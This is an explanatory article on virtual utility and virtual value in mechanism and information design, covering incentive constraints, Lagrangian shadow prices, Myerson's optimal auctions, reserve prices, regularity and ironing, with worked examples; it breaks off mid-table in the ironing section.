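# Virtual utility in mechanism design and information design

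## Private information, incentive constraints and shadow prices

Mechanism design studies which rules an auction, contract, tax or vote should follow when the participants know things the designer does not. Information design takes the rules as given and studies what to tell the participants. In both fields, people lie or disobey when they gain by it, so a workable plan has to satisfy a set of inequalities called incentive constraints. Virtual utility is a payoff adjusted by the shadow prices of these constraints. Under the right conditions, a designer can maximise this adjusted payoff without imposing the constraints separately. The best-known special case is a buyer's virtual value, a standard tool of auction theory.

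A participant's type is their private information, such as how much a buyer values an object. A mechanism is a rule that turns participants' reports into outcomes and payments. Its designer may be a seller seeking revenue, a government seeking to raise welfare, or a neutral go-between. The idea of a mechanism goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who described it as a communication system in 1960 and in 1972 added the question of whether self-interested people would report truthfully, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007).

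### One seller, one buyer and a mediator

Roger Myerson, who developed much of the theory, gives a small example in his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007). A seller has one object and values it at either $0 or $80. A potential buyer values it at either $20 or $100. Each knows their own value and thinks the other's two possible values are equally likely. Both can gain from trade unless the seller's value is $80 and the buyer's is $20. A mediator asks each of them for their value and then proposes terms.

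Splitting the difference looks fair, but it fails as a plan because it can reward the seller for lying. Under this plan, the two sides trade whenever the buyer's reported value is higher than the seller's, at a price halfway between the two reports. Consider a seller whose value is $0 and who expects the buyer to be honest. If the seller reports $0, the price is $10 or $50 with equal chance, so the expected profit is $30. If the seller reports $80, there is a sale at $90 half the time and no sale otherwise, so the expected profit is $45.

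The mediator can fix it by making the lie less attractive. Call the $0 seller and the $100 buyer eager, and the other two types reluctant. Suppose two eager traders always trade at $50, two reluctant traders never trade, and an eager trader who meets a reluctant one trades with probability q and makes a profit of y. An honest eager seller then expects ½qy + ½·50, and one who claims to be reluctant expects ½q(100 − y). Honesty is at least as profitable as long as q is at most 25/(50 − y). The reluctant party to such a trade earns 20 − y, and walks away if y is above 20. Setting y = 20 allows the largest q, which is 5/6. A worthwhile trade still fails with probability 1/12 overall, and Myerson shows that this figure can't be lowered if both traders must be willing to take part and report honestly.

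### The revelation principle

So far the mediator has considered only plans in which people tell the truth. The revelation principle shows that haggling, or a scheme that tolerates some lying, can't do better. An equilibrium of a mechanism is a pattern of behaviour from which no participant gains by deviating alone. For any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is another mechanism that only asks participants for their types, in which honesty is an equilibrium and produces the same outcome.

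The proof constructs a new mechanism from the given equilibrium, in which a participant of type t sends some message m(t). In the new mechanism, the participant reports a type, and a report of t′ leads to whatever the old mechanism delivered after the message m(t′). Falsely reporting t′ therefore has the same effect as sending m(t′) in the old mechanism. Type t could not gain from sending that message in equilibrium, so it cannot gain from lying in the new mechanism.

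For example, the split-the-difference plan has an equilibrium in which the seller always claims $80 and the buyer is honest, so trade happens at $90 exactly when the buyer's value is $100. A mediator who ignores the seller's report and offers the buyer a price of $90 gets the same result without anyone lying. The same argument applies to hidden actions. The mediator works out what each person would have done in the old equilibrium and recommends that action. No one can gain by disobeying, because they could then have gained by acting differently in the old equilibrium.

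Allan Gibbard published a first version of the revelation principle in 1973. Several economists then extended it independently, and Myerson gave the most general form. The principle makes the designer's problem manageable, because the designer can maximise an objective subject to a list of inequalities instead of comparing every conceivable institution. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out that a mechanism with one good equilibrium may also have bad ones, which the principle does not help to avoid. For information design, *Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) lists the working assumptions: the designer can pick the equilibrium, every way of informing people is feasible and free, there is one designer, and the setting is static.

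### Three kinds of constraint

Take a mechanism for selling one object to one buyer. A buyer who reports the value v′ receives the object with probability q(v′) and pays p(v′) on average. The truth-telling constraint is

v·q(v) − p(v) ≥ v·q(v′) − p(v′), for every true value v and every false report v′.

The incentive constraints require that no type gain by reporting another type. There is one inequality for each ordered pair of distinct types, so ten types give ninety inequalities.

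The participation constraint is

v·q(v) − p(v) ≥ 0, for every v.

No type does worse by taking part than by staying out, where staying out is worth zero.

The obedience constraint applies when people choose actions that the designer can only recommend. Suppose the payoff from an action a depends on an unknown state of the world θ, which has probability ψ(θ). The designer recommends a in state θ with probability σ(a|θ), and the person's payoff is u(a, θ). Obedience requires

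Σ ψ(θ)·σ(a|θ)·u(a, θ) ≥ Σ ψ(θ)·σ(a|θ)·u(a′, θ), for every recommended a and every alternative a′,

with both sums running over the states. No one gains by disobeying a recommended action, given what the recommendation itself reveals about the state. Bergemann and Morris use a firm that can invest or not. Good and bad states are equally likely, and investing earns x (between 0 and 1) in the good state and loses 1 in the bad one. If a government recommends investment with probability G in the good state and B in the bad state, the firm follows the advice only if ½·G·x − ½·B ≥ 0.

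Obedience also matters where the hidden action is effort. In another of Myerson's examples, a project costs 100 and returns 240 if it succeeds. A diligent manager succeeds with probability ½. A manager who abuses the position succeeds with probability ¼ and gets private benefits worth 30. Suppose the manager invests 50 of their own money, losing it if the project fails and getting it back plus w if the project succeeds. The manager will be diligent only if ½w − ½·50 ≥ 30 + ¼w − ¾·50, so w must be at least 70. At w = 70, the manager expects a net gain of 10. Participation alone would require only w ≥ 50, so the obedience constraint determines the minimum wage and the participation constraint is slack.

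Bergemann and Morris's *Static Information Design* (2016) distinguishes basic mechanism design, where the designer chooses the rules of the game and takes people's information as given, from information design, where the designer chooses the information and takes the rules as given. Mechanism design problems typically have truth-telling and participation constraints. Information design problems have only obedience constraints when the designer doesn't need to ask people for information.

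All three inequalities are linear in the designer's choice variables, which are the probabilities q and σ and the average payment p. The mediator's problem multiplies a probability of trade by a price, but Myerson makes it linear by treating the product as a single variable. With finitely many types, states and actions, a designer with a linear objective therefore faces a linear programme, and the standard theory of pricing constraints applies.

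### Putting a price on a constraint

The technique is easiest to see in a problem without people, such as maximising 2a + b subject to a + b ≤ 1, with a and b each between 0 and 1. The solution is a = 1 and b = 0, with value 2, because increasing a adds twice as much to the objective as increasing b by the same amount.

Now drop the limit on a + b and charge for breaking it. Every unit by which a + b exceeds 1 costs λ, and every unit of unused room earns λ. The objective becomes

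2a + b + λ(1 − a − b) = (2 − λ)a + (1 − λ)b + λ.

This expression is the Lagrangian, and λ is the multiplier, or shadow price, of the constraint. Instead of imposing the constraint, the Lagrangian subtracts λ for each unit by which it is violated. We can therefore choose a and b separately, setting each to 1 if its coefficient is positive and to 0 if it is negative.

| Price λ | Best a | Best b | Value of the priced problem | Is a + b ≤ 1? |
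|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | no |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | no |
| 1 | 1 | anything from 0 to 1 | 2 | only if b = 0 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | yes |
| 2 | anything from 0 to 1 | 0 | 2 | yes |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | yes |

The priced value never falls below 2. Any plan that respects the limit has 1 − a − b ≥ 0, so the extra term never lowers its value. Each price therefore gives an upper bound on the true optimum. Minimising over λ finds the lowest of these bounds, which here equals the true optimum. Strong duality means that, at the best prices, the priced problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one.

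The priced problem and the original problem can have the same optimal value but different optimal plans. At λ = 1, each unit of b adds 1 to the objective and incurs a charge of 1, so the plans a = 1, b = 1 and a = 1, b = 0 have the same priced value, although only the second is feasible. At λ = 2, the plan a = 0, b = 0 respects the limit and solves the priced problem, but its true value is zero because its priced value of 2 comes entirely from the credit for unused room under the limit.

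Complementary slackness rules out that second kind of error. It requires any constraint with a positive multiplier to hold with equality, so λ(1 − a − b) = 0 and unused room adds nothing to the priced value. In general, when strong duality holds and the prices are the best ones, a plan solves the original problem if and only if it solves the priced problem, satisfies the constraints and meets complementary slackness. Freund (2004) proves this in *Duality Theory of Constrained Optimization*. In the example, only a = 1, b = 0 meets all three conditions, whichever best price the designer uses.

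A price of λ = 1.5 avoids the indifference and singles out the right plan, but only because the limit happens to be 1. The lecture notes *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* explain a shadow price as what a firm would pay for one more unit of a raw material, which also explains why there is a range of best prices here. Raising the limit from 1 to 1.1 raises the optimum by 0.1, a rate of 1, while lowering it to 0.9 lowers the optimum by 0.2, a rate of 2. Every price between those two rates is a best price. With a limit of 1.5, however, the true optimum is a = 1, b = ½, with value 2.5, and both rates equal 1. The only best price is then λ = 1, at which b does not affect the priced objective, so b = ½ has to come from the constraint.

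Strong duality can fail too. If the limit stays at 1.5 but a and b must be whole numbers, the best feasible plan is a = 1, b = 0, worth 2, while the lowest priced value stays at 2.5. Letting b equal ½ closes the gap. In a mechanism, the counterpart of half a unit is a lottery in which the buyer gets the object with probability ½, which is one reason to write mechanisms in terms of probabilities. Strong duality holds for a convex problem, such as any linear programme, if the constraints are linear and at least one plan is feasible, under a mild technical condition given in Rosenberg's *Extreme Abridgement of Boyd and Vandenberghe's Convex Optimization*. Pricing is still worth trying on non-convex problems. *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* describes it as "fail-safe" for arbitrary functions, in that any solution it finds is a true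 one, though it may find none.

Incentive constraints have shadow prices in the same sense. If the manager's private benefit from abusing the position fell from 30 to 29, the required wage would drop from 70 to 66. The investors pay this wage half the time, so their expected profit would rise by 2, which is the shadow price of the obedience constraint. The participation constraint has a shadow price of zero because it is slack at a wage of 70.

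A designer can price every incentive constraint at once by attaching a multiplier to each requirement that one type should not claim to be another, or that a person told to do one thing should not do something else, and collecting the terms in the payoff. The resulting payoff is virtual utility. Myerson's *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility* derives it for obedience constraints, among others. Once the truth-telling constraints are priced, they no longer tie one type's outcome to another's, so the designer can look for the best outcome type by type, just as pricing untied a from b in the small example. As in that example, though, a plan that people will follow and one that they will not may give the same virtual utility. The designer therefore needs to know when maximizing virtual utility still leads to the right plan.

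## The virtual value of a buyer

For a seller with one object, the adjusted payoff has an explicit formula that depends only on the probabilities of the buyer's possible values. Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, derived it without multipliers. He calculated how much a buyer must be allowed to keep in return for honesty and subtracted that amount from the buyer's value.

Each bidder's value v lies between a lowest value a and a highest value b. The seller doesn't know v, but knows F(v), the probability that the value is at most v, and the density f(v), which measures how much probability lies close to v. Bidders' values are independent. As before, a bidder who reports v wins with probability q(v) and pays p(v) on average, where q(v) and p(v) now also average over the other bidders' values. An honest bidder's expected payoff is U(v) = v·q(v) − p(v).

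### What honesty requires

A bidder with value v who reports v′ gets the same chance of winning, at the same average payment, as a bidder whose value really is v′. The only difference is that winning is worth v − v′ more to the liar. The truth-telling constraint is therefore

U(v) ≥ U(v′) + (v − v′)·q(v′).

The same constraint with v and v′ swapped stops the v′ bidder from claiming v. For v above v′, the two together give

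(v − v′)·q(v′) ≤ U(v) − U(v′) ≤ (v − v′)·q(v).

The outer terms show that q(v′) is at most q(v), so the probability of winning never falls as the value rises. The middle term shows how fast the payoff grows. Dividing by v − v′ and letting v′ approach v gives a slope of q(v), and adding up the slopes gives the envelope formula:

U(v) = U(a) + ∫ₐᵛ q(s) ds.

The converse also holds. Suppose q never falls and the payoff follows the envelope formula. A bidder with value v who reports truthfully gets U(v′) plus the area under q between v′ and v, for any lower value v′. Reporting v′ instead would give the bidder U(v′) + (v − v′)·q(v′), which is no larger because q never falls. A similar comparison shows that the bidder cannot gain by exaggerating. The truth-telling constraints therefore reduce to the requirements that q never falls and that the payoff follows the envelope formula. The participation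 constraints reduce to U(a) ≥ 0, because no type has a lower payoff than the lowest type.

In the simplest case, a fixed price of ½, the probability q(v) that a buyer with value v gets the object jumps from 0 to 1 at v = ½. A buyer with value 0.8 therefore has a payoff of 0.3, which is the area under q up to 0.8. This payoff is an information rent, the payoff a participant keeps because the designer cannot see their type.

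### Removing the payments

A bidder's payment is the value they receive minus the payoff they keep, or v·q(v) − U(v). To find its average, the seller needs the average of U. By the envelope formula, this is

∫ₐᵇ U(v)·f(v) dv = U(a) + ∫ₐᵇ [∫ₐᵛ q(s) ds]·f(v) dv.

The double integral takes each value v and adds up the winning probabilities of all the values s below it. Reversing the order gives the same total: take each s and count all the values v above it, since q(s) enters the payoff of every one of them. Brown University's *Myerson’s Optimal Auction Design* (2025) sets out the change of limits in detail, in an equivalent version that starts from payments. The probability of a value above s is 1 − F(s), so

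∫ₐᵇ U(v)·f(v) dv = U(a) + ∫ₐᵇ q(s)·(1 − F(s)) ds.

Multiplying and dividing the last integrand by f(s) turns it into an average over the bidder's values. Subtracting it from the average of v·q(v) gives

expected payment = ∫ₐᵇ q(v)·[v − (1 − F(v))/f(v)]·f(v) dv − U(a).

The expression in square brackets is the bidder's virtual value. Adding up over all bidders gives the revenue identity:

expected revenue = expected virtual value of the winner − the sum of the lowest types' payoffs,

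where an unsold object counts as zero. The first term on the right is the expected virtual surplus, the surplus from trade with virtual values in place of true ones.

Payments affect the right-hand side only through U(a), which a revenue-maximising seller sets to zero, so the seller only has to decide who wins. Without the requirement that q never fall, the seller can maximise pointwise. For each combination of values, the seller gives the object to the bidder with the highest virtual value, or keeps it if every virtual value is negative. If each bidder's virtual value rises with the true value, this rule also meets the requirement on q.

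The identity also explains why different auctions can raise the same revenue on average. Take two bidders whose values are uniform on [0,1]. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the other's bid. Both bid their values, so the average price is the average of the lower value, 1/3. In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid. In equilibrium both bid half their value, so the average price is half the average of the higher value, which is half of 2/3, or 1/3. The same bidder wins in both auctions and a bidder with value zero has an expected payoff of zero in either, so the expected revenue must be the same. Myerson states this as a general theorem and obtains William Vickrey's 1961 results on the equivalence of standard auctions as a special case.

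### Rent per buyer, or marginal revenue

The fraction (1 − F)/f is the extra rent the seller leaves to higher types per unit of extra sales to this type. Suppose the seller raises the chance of winning by a small amount ε for values in a narrow band of width d around v. By the envelope formula, the payoff of every type above the band rises by ε·d. Those types have total probability 1 − F(v), so the seller gives away ε·d·(1 − F(v)) in rent. The band has probability f(v)·d, so the chance of a sale rises by ε·f(v)·d. Dividing the rent by the extra sales gives (1 − F(v))/f(v). Quint (2023), in *Recurring Themes in Auction Theory and Mechanism Design*, likewise explains that selling to a buyer at one value lowers what the seller can get from that buyer at higher values, and that the fraction compares how likely the higher values are with how likely this one is.

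With one buyer whose value v is uniform on [0,1], the virtual value is v − (1 − v) = 2v − 1. If the seller cuts a fixed price from 0.60 to 0.59, an extra 1% of possible buyers pay 0.59, which adds 0.0059 to expected revenue, but the 40% who would have paid 0.60 each pay 0.01 less, which subtracts 0.0040. The net gain is 0.0019, or 0.19 per unit of extra sales, which is the average virtual value of the new buyers, whose virtual values run from 0.18 to 0.20. A buyer with value 0.3 has a virtual value of −0.4. Selling to this buyer would benefit both sides, but the seller would give up more in rent to higher types than the object is worth to this buyer. At the top of the range there are no higher types, so the virtual value equals the true value.

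Bulow and Roberts (1989), in *The Simple Economics of Optimal Auctions*, recognised this as the standard calculation of a monopolist's marginal revenue. Picture a large population of customers whose values follow F. At a price r, a fraction 1 − F(r) of them buy, and revenue is r·(1 − F(r)). Selling one more unit requires a price cut of 1/f(r), which the monopolist also has to give to the 1 − F(r) existing customers. Marginal revenue is therefore

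r − (1 − F(r))/f(r),

which is the virtual value of a customer whose value is exactly r. Bulow and Roberts note that this is what Myerson called "virtual utility". In their version of the auction, the seller draws a demand curve for each bidder, derives marginal revenue from it, and sells to the bidder with the highest marginal revenue if it is positive. Bidders with different distributions correspond to separate markets in which a monopolist can charge different prices.

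Reading virtual value as marginal revenue makes the theory easier to remember and guards against the mistake of assuming that each sale brings in the winner's virtual value. *Auctions Versus Negotiations* (Bulow and Klemperer, 1996) gives the example of an auction with bidders' values uniform between 0 and 1 that ends at a price of 0.6. The winner's value could be anything from 0.6 to 1, so the winner's marginal revenue is between 0.2 and 1, with an average of 0.6. Revenue and virtual value are equal on average, just as a monopolist's price equals the average marginal revenue of all the units sold. Quint points out a related check on the formula: a buyer's virtual value averages out to the lowest possible value, a, because a seller who always sells to a lone buyer can charge no more than a.

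### The seller's own value and news about quality

Myerson's formula is more general than the one above. It allows for the object being worth v₀ to the seller, and for bidders knowing something about its quality that would matter to the others. For example, one bidder for a painting may simply like it, while another may know that it is an old master. The other bidders would have reason to change their valuations if they learned what the second bidder knows, but not if they learned that the first likes the painting.

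Myerson captures this with a revision effect eᵢ(vᵢ), the amount by which everyone else, including the seller, would revise their own valuation on learning that bidder i's initial estimate is vᵢ. With all estimates known, the object is worth vᵢ plus the other bidders' revision effects to bidder i, and v₀ plus all the revision effects to the seller. The gain from selling to bidder i is the difference, vᵢ − v₀ − eᵢ(vᵢ). The virtual value becomes

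cᵢ(vᵢ) = vᵢ − eᵢ(vᵢ) − (1 − Fᵢ(vᵢ))/fᵢ(vᵢ),

and the seller maximises the expected value of cᵢ(vᵢ) − v₀ for the winning bidder. The revision effect comes off because good news about quality also makes the object more valuable to keep. For example, suppose a bidder's estimate is 80 on a uniform range from 0 to 100, and the news would lead everyone else to add 6. The virtual value is then 80 − 6 − 20 = 54, and the seller would rather keep the object than sell to this bidder if v₀ is above 54.

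The payments have to make this allocation honest. For given reports by the others, let qᵢ(s) be the probability that bidder i wins after reporting s, and let wᵢ be bidder i's revised valuation. Myerson's rule charges

wᵢ·qᵢ(vᵢ) − ∫ₐᵛ qᵢ(s) ds,

with the integral running from the bidder's lowest possible estimate up to the reported one. When virtual values rise with the estimates, this becomes much simpler. Losers pay nothing, and the winner pays the lowest estimate that would still have won, plus the other bidders' revision effects. The winner's own report has no effect on the price, so shading it can only risk losing a profitable purchase. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Optimal Auctions*, describe the case without revision effects as a second-price auction with a reserve, held in "virtual valuation space".

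Myerson also considers a seller who is wrong about the densities or the revision effects. A seller who misjudges the densities may choose the wrong winner and lose revenue, but bidders still have no reason to lie, because the densities do not appear in the payment formula. A mistake about the revision effects is more serious, because they do enter the payments and bidders may then gain by misreporting.

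### Two equal bidders and a reserve price

In the earlier example, two bidders have values uniform on [0,1] and the seller has no use for the object. A bidder with value v has a virtual value of 2v − 1, which is negative when v is below ½. The bidder with the higher value always has the higher virtual value, so the best auction is a second-price auction with a reserve price (the lowest price the seller will accept) of ½.

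Jackson and colleagues check this by calculating expected revenue for every reserve R. With probability R², both values are below R and there is no sale. With probability 2R(1 − R), exactly one is above R and the price is R. With probability (1 − R)², both are above R and the price averages (1 + 2R)/3. Expected revenue is therefore (1 + 3R² − 4R³)/3, which is highest at R = ½. This reserve raises expected revenue from 1/3, its value without a reserve, to 5/12.

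| Bidders' values | Probability | Average price without a reserve | Average price with a reserve of ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both below ½ | 1/4 | 1/6 | no sale |
| One below, one above | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Both above ½ | 1/4 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The reserve loses 1/24 in expected revenue from cases where both values are below ½ and gains 1/8 from cases where only one is, for a net gain of 1/12. Virtual values give the same figure more directly. When both values are below ½, the higher one averages 1/3, so the winner's virtual value averages −1/3. This happens a quarter of the time, so refusing to sell in these cases raises expected revenue by 1/12. Roughgarden (2016) points out in *Revenue-Maximizing Auctions* that no other auction format can raise more than 5/12 in expected revenue from these bidders.

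The reserve stays at ½ however many such bidders there are, because each bidder's virtual value depends only on that bidder's own distribution. With n bidders, a reserve of ½ leaves the object unsold with probability (½)ⁿ, so the reserve matters less as n grows. The reserve does depend on how much the seller values keeping the object. If that value were 0.2, the reserve would solve 2r − 1 = 0.2, which gives r = 0.6.

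A 2008 field experiment by Ostrovsky and Schwarz on Yahoo's search advertising auctions, described by Roughgarden, gives some support for this. They estimated advertisers' values for about half a million keywords and used the theory to calculate the best reserve for each. Yahoo's reserve was 10 cents for every keyword, but the calculated reserve for many was 30 or 40 cents. Yahoo cautiously set new reserves halfway between the old and calculated ones, and revenue rose by several percent. The change worked especially well for valuable keywords with fewer than six bidders. The experiment isn't a clean test of the formula, because Yahoo's auction did not reward honest bidding, so Ostrovsky and Schwarz had to infer the values from the bids.

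Adding a bidder may raise revenue more than setting the right reserve price. When values are uniform on [0, 1], one buyer facing the best price of ½ brings in 1/4 on average, while two bidders with no reserve bring in 1/3. Bulow and Klemperer show that an extra bidder is worth at least as much as the best reserve for any number of symmetric bidders, if virtual values rise with true values and no bidder values the object less than the seller does. In the optimal auction, the seller can keep the object, which counts as zero, whereas in the larger auction the seller can sell to the extra bidder, whose virtual value averages at least zero. That virtual value may be above or below zero in a given auction, but the seller sells to the extra bidder only when it is the highest.

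### When the lower value wins

When bidders' values come from different distributions, a seller who wants to maximize revenue may have to turn down the bidder with the highest value. Suppose A's value is uniform on [0,1] and B's is uniform on [0,2]. A's virtual value is 2v − 1. For B, F(v) = v/2 and f(v) = ½, so the virtual value is v − (2 − v) = 2v − 2. If A's value is 0.9 and B's is 1.3, their virtual values are 0.8 and 0.6. A wins and pays 0.8, the value at which A's virtual value would equal B's.

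Here the seller would have earned more from an ordinary second-price auction, in which B would have paid 0.9. The seller gains when B's value is higher, because passing over B at a value of 1.3 makes it riskier for a B with a much higher value to report a low one. Selling to B at a value of 1.3 means leaving rent to every type of B between 1.3 and 2, a deduction of 0.7, while selling to A at a value of 0.9 leaves rent only to types of A between 0.9 and 1, a deduction of 0.1.

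A comparison with a simpler rule shows how much this is worth. Suppose the seller offers the object to B at a price of 1 and, if B refuses, to A at 0.5, the values at which their virtual values are zero. Under the virtual-value rule, B instead needs a value above 1.4 to win when A's value is 0.9.

- B's value is above 1.4 with probability 0.3, and B then pays 1.4 instead of 1. This adds 0.12 to expected revenue.
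- B's value is between 1 and 1.4 with probability 0.2. A then wins and pays 0.7 on average, where B would have paid 1. This takes away 0.06.

Averaged over A's values as well, revenue is 5/12 (about 0.417) in the ordinary second-price auction without a reserve, 0.625 with the two fixed offers, and 31/48 (about 0.646) under the virtual-value rule. Most of the improvement in this example comes from setting a separate reserve for each bidder. The handicap on B then raises revenue by about 3%.

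Bulow and Roberts give a more extreme example, in which A's value is uniform between 0 and 10 and B's is uniform between 10 and 30. B always values the object more, but under the virtual-value rule A with a value of 8 beats B with a value of 17 and pays 7. An ordinary ascending auction raises 5 on average, because B wins at the price where A drops out. A minimum bid of 15 increases average revenue to 11.25, and the virtual-value rule increases it to about 12.1. Klemperer (2004), in *A Survey of Auction Theory*, gives the general reason for favouring weaker bidders. If one demand curve lies further out than another by a fixed quantity, a buyer on the inner curve has a higher marginal revenue than a buyer with the same value on the outer curve.

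### What the identity assumes

The derivation needs each type to be a single number, so that types have an order and the payoff can accumulate from the lowest type to the highest. It also needs independent values, so that a bidder who reports v′ has the same chance of winning as one whose value is v′. If values were correlated, the two would expect different competition, and the seller could exploit the difference. Bidders must also be risk-neutral, caring only about average gains and losses, and their payoff must be value minus payment, with no budget limit. Alaei, Fu and colleagues show in *The Simple Economics of Approximately Optimal Auctions* that when types have several dimensions, or bidders are risk-averse or have budgets, selling to the bidder with the highest marginal revenue may no longer be optimal.

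The identity can fail when bidders are risk-averse, even if the winner stays the same. In a first-price auction, a risk-averse bidder bids more than a risk-neutral one, giving up some profit for a better chance of winning. In a second-price auction, the same bidder still bids their true value. As Klemperer explains, the first-price auction then raises more money, although the two would raise the same amount from risk-neutral bidders.

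Using the identity to choose an auction requires further assumptions. The seller must know the distributions and be able to keep a promise not to sell below the reserve. Bulow and Roberts add that the winner must not be able to resell the object. Otherwise, A, whose value is 0.9, could buy it for 0.8 and resell it to B, whose value is 1.3, and both would bid with this in mind.

The identity holds for any mechanism that meets the truth-telling constraints, as long as the calculation subtracts whatever the lowest types receive, so it can also be used to compare auctions that are not optimal. When bidders are unequal, the weaker one bids closer to their true value in a first-price auction and sometimes wins despite having the lower value, which never happens in a second-price auction. Quint describes how René Kirkegaard used the identity to compare the two formats. Only the cases in which they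 pick different winners matter, and the seller earns more from the format whose winners have the higher average virtual value in those cases.

The identity also doesn't require virtual values to rise with true values. Suppose a buyer's density is 1.5 for values below ½ and 0.5 for values from ½ to 1. The virtual value is 2v − 2/3 below ½ and 2v − 1 above it, so it drops from 1/3 to 0 at ½. A fixed price of 0.4 sells with probability 0.4 and raises 0.16. The virtual values of the buyers who accept, weighted by probability, also add up to 0.16. But suppose the seller chooses between two such bidders by picking the one with the higher virtual value. A bidder with value 0.49 has a virtual value of about 0.31 and would beat a bidder with value 0.6, whose virtual value is 0.2. The second bidder could then improve their chances by reporting a lower value, so the seller can't count on honest reports.

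## Regularity and ironing

The revenue identity still held when the bidder with value 0.49 beat the one with value 0.6. The seller erred by maximising virtual surplus without checking that higher values win at least as often as lower ones. Economists call a distribution regular if it makes this check unnecessary. For other distributions, Myerson developed ironing, which replaces the virtual value with an averaged version that the seller can maximise without the check.

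### The step that needs regularity

Truthful reporting requires that payoffs follow the envelope formula and that the probability of winning, q(v), never fall as v rises. The seller can always meet the first requirement by choosing the right payments. The second restricts how q(v) varies across types, so pointwise maximisation, which chooses q(v) separately for each type, may violate it.

A distribution is regular if its virtual value never falls as the true value rises. Myerson uses this property at a single point in the argument. Suppose a bidder wins with value s because no rival has a higher virtual value. If the same bidder had a higher value t, the virtual value would be at least as high, so the bidder would still win against the same rivals. The probability of winning therefore never falls, and the constraint that the seller left out holds anyway. (Myerson's own definition requires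 the virtual value to rise strictly, which also means that ties have probability zero.)

The monotone hazard rate condition is stronger than regularity and often easier to check. It requires that the hazard rate, f(v)/(1 − F(v)), never fall as v rises. The hazard rate is the rate at which the remaining buyers drop out as the price rises past v. Its reciprocal, (1 − F(v))/f(v), is the deduction in the virtual value, so under this condition the deduction never rises and the virtual value rises at least as fast as the value itself. Regularity allows the deduction to rise, as long as it rises no faster than the value.

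| Distribution of values | Virtual value | Hazard rate | Regular? | Monotone hazard rate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [0,1] | 2v − 1 | 1/(1 − v) | yes | yes |
| Exponential, 1 − F(v) = e^(−v) | v − 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Power law, 1 − F(v) = 1/(1 + v)² | (v − 1)/2 | 2/(1 + v) | yes | no |
| Equal-revenue, 1 − F(v) = 1/v from v = 1 up | 0 | 1/v | only just | no |
| Density 1.5 below ½ and 0.5 above | 2v − 2/3, then 2v − 1 | rises to 6, drops to 2, rises again | no | no |
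| Exponential, with every value below 1 raised to 1 | 1 at v = 1, then v − 1 | spike at 1, then 1 | no | no |

The equal-revenue distribution is so named because every price r of at least 1 sells with probability 1/r and so yields an expected revenue of exactly 1. Marginal revenue is therefore zero throughout, so the virtual value is constant at zero.

The last row comes from *Beyond Regularity* (Feng and Jin, 2024), which argues that irregular distributions are common in practice. Suppose values are exponential, but a dealer will buy the object from anyone for 1, so nobody values it at less. About 63% of buyers then have a value of exactly 1. So many buyers share this value that the rent per extra sale is negligible, and their virtual value is 1. Just above 1, buyers are thinly spread again, and the virtual value drops to nearly 0. The virtual value also drops after any other atom, meaning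 a single value with positive probability, unless no buyer has a higher value. A regular distribution can therefore have an atom only at its highest value.

Feng and Jin propose a weaker condition, quasi-regularity. It requires that the revenue from a price v, divided by the probability that the buyer refuses it, never rise with v. If values start at zero, this is equivalent to requiring that the average virtual value of buyers whose value is at most v never fall as v rises. Both irregular distributions in the table satisfy this condition. Some guarantees for regular distributions still hold in a weaker form. A second-price auction with the right reserve is optimal for identical regular bidders, while for identical quasi-regular bidders it always earns at least half of the optimal revenue, but in the worst case no more than about 68%. When bidders have different quasi-regular distributions,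 offering everyone the same well-chosen price earns at least 27% of the optimum, whereas no positive fraction is guaranteed for arbitrary distributions.

### A buyer worth 1, 2 or 3

An example with three types shows what goes wrong without regularity. A buyer values the object at 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. With separate values, selling to one type leaves every higher type a rent equal to the gap between that type's value and the next one up. The virtual value is therefore

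v − (next value − v)·(1 − F(v))/f(v).

| Value | Probability | Probability of a higher value | Virtual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 − 0.4/0.6 = 1/3 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2 − 0.3/0.1 = −1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 3 |

Buyers with value 3 are three times as common as buyers with value 2, so selling to value 2 costs more in rent than it brings in. Pointwise maximisation therefore sells to values 1 and 3 but not 2. The expected virtual value of this allocation is 0.6·(1/3) + 0.3·3 = 1.1.

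This promise fails because the payments it requires give some buyers a reason to lie. The buyer with value 1 pays 1. The buyer with value 2 could claim to have value 1 and gain 1, so the seller has to pay this buyer 1 to leave without the object. The buyer with value 3 could claim that cash too, so the seller can charge at most 2 for the object. If everyone were honest, average revenue would be 0.6·1 − 0.1·1 + 0.3·2 = 1.1. But the buyer with value 1 would rather claim to have value 2 and take the cash, and the buyer with value 3 would rather claim to have value 1 and pay 1 instead of 2. If those two types lie, the seller loses 0.4 on average.

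The highest feasible revenue is 1.0. Expected virtual surplus is 0.2·q(1) − 0.1·q(2) + 0.9·q(3). Truthful reporting is optimal only if q(1) is at most q(2), so the first two terms add up to at most 0.1·q(2). Since q(2) and q(3) are at most 1, the total can't exceed 1.0. A fixed price of 1 achieves this revenue, while a price of 2 raises 0.8 and a price of 3 raises 0.9.

### Ironing as an algorithm

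Ironing finds the stretches where the virtual value moves the wrong way and averages over them. Myerson's procedure has four steps.

1. Move to quantiles. Rank buyers from the lowest value to the highest, so that a buyer with value v has rank z = F(v), and let h(z) be the virtual value at rank z.
2. Cumulate. Let H(z) be the total of h from rank 0 up to rank z.
3. Take the convex hull. Let G be the highest convex function that never exceeds H. Its graph is the shape of a string pulled tight underneath the graph of H.
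4. Differentiate. The ironed virtual value of v is the slope of G at rank F(v).

A convex function has a slope that never falls, so the ironed virtual value never falls either. If the distribution is regular, H is already convex and ironing changes nothing. In the example, the steps give:

| Rank z | H(z) | G(z) | Slope of G just below z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6/7 ≈ 0.086 | 1/7 |
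| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1/7 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3 |

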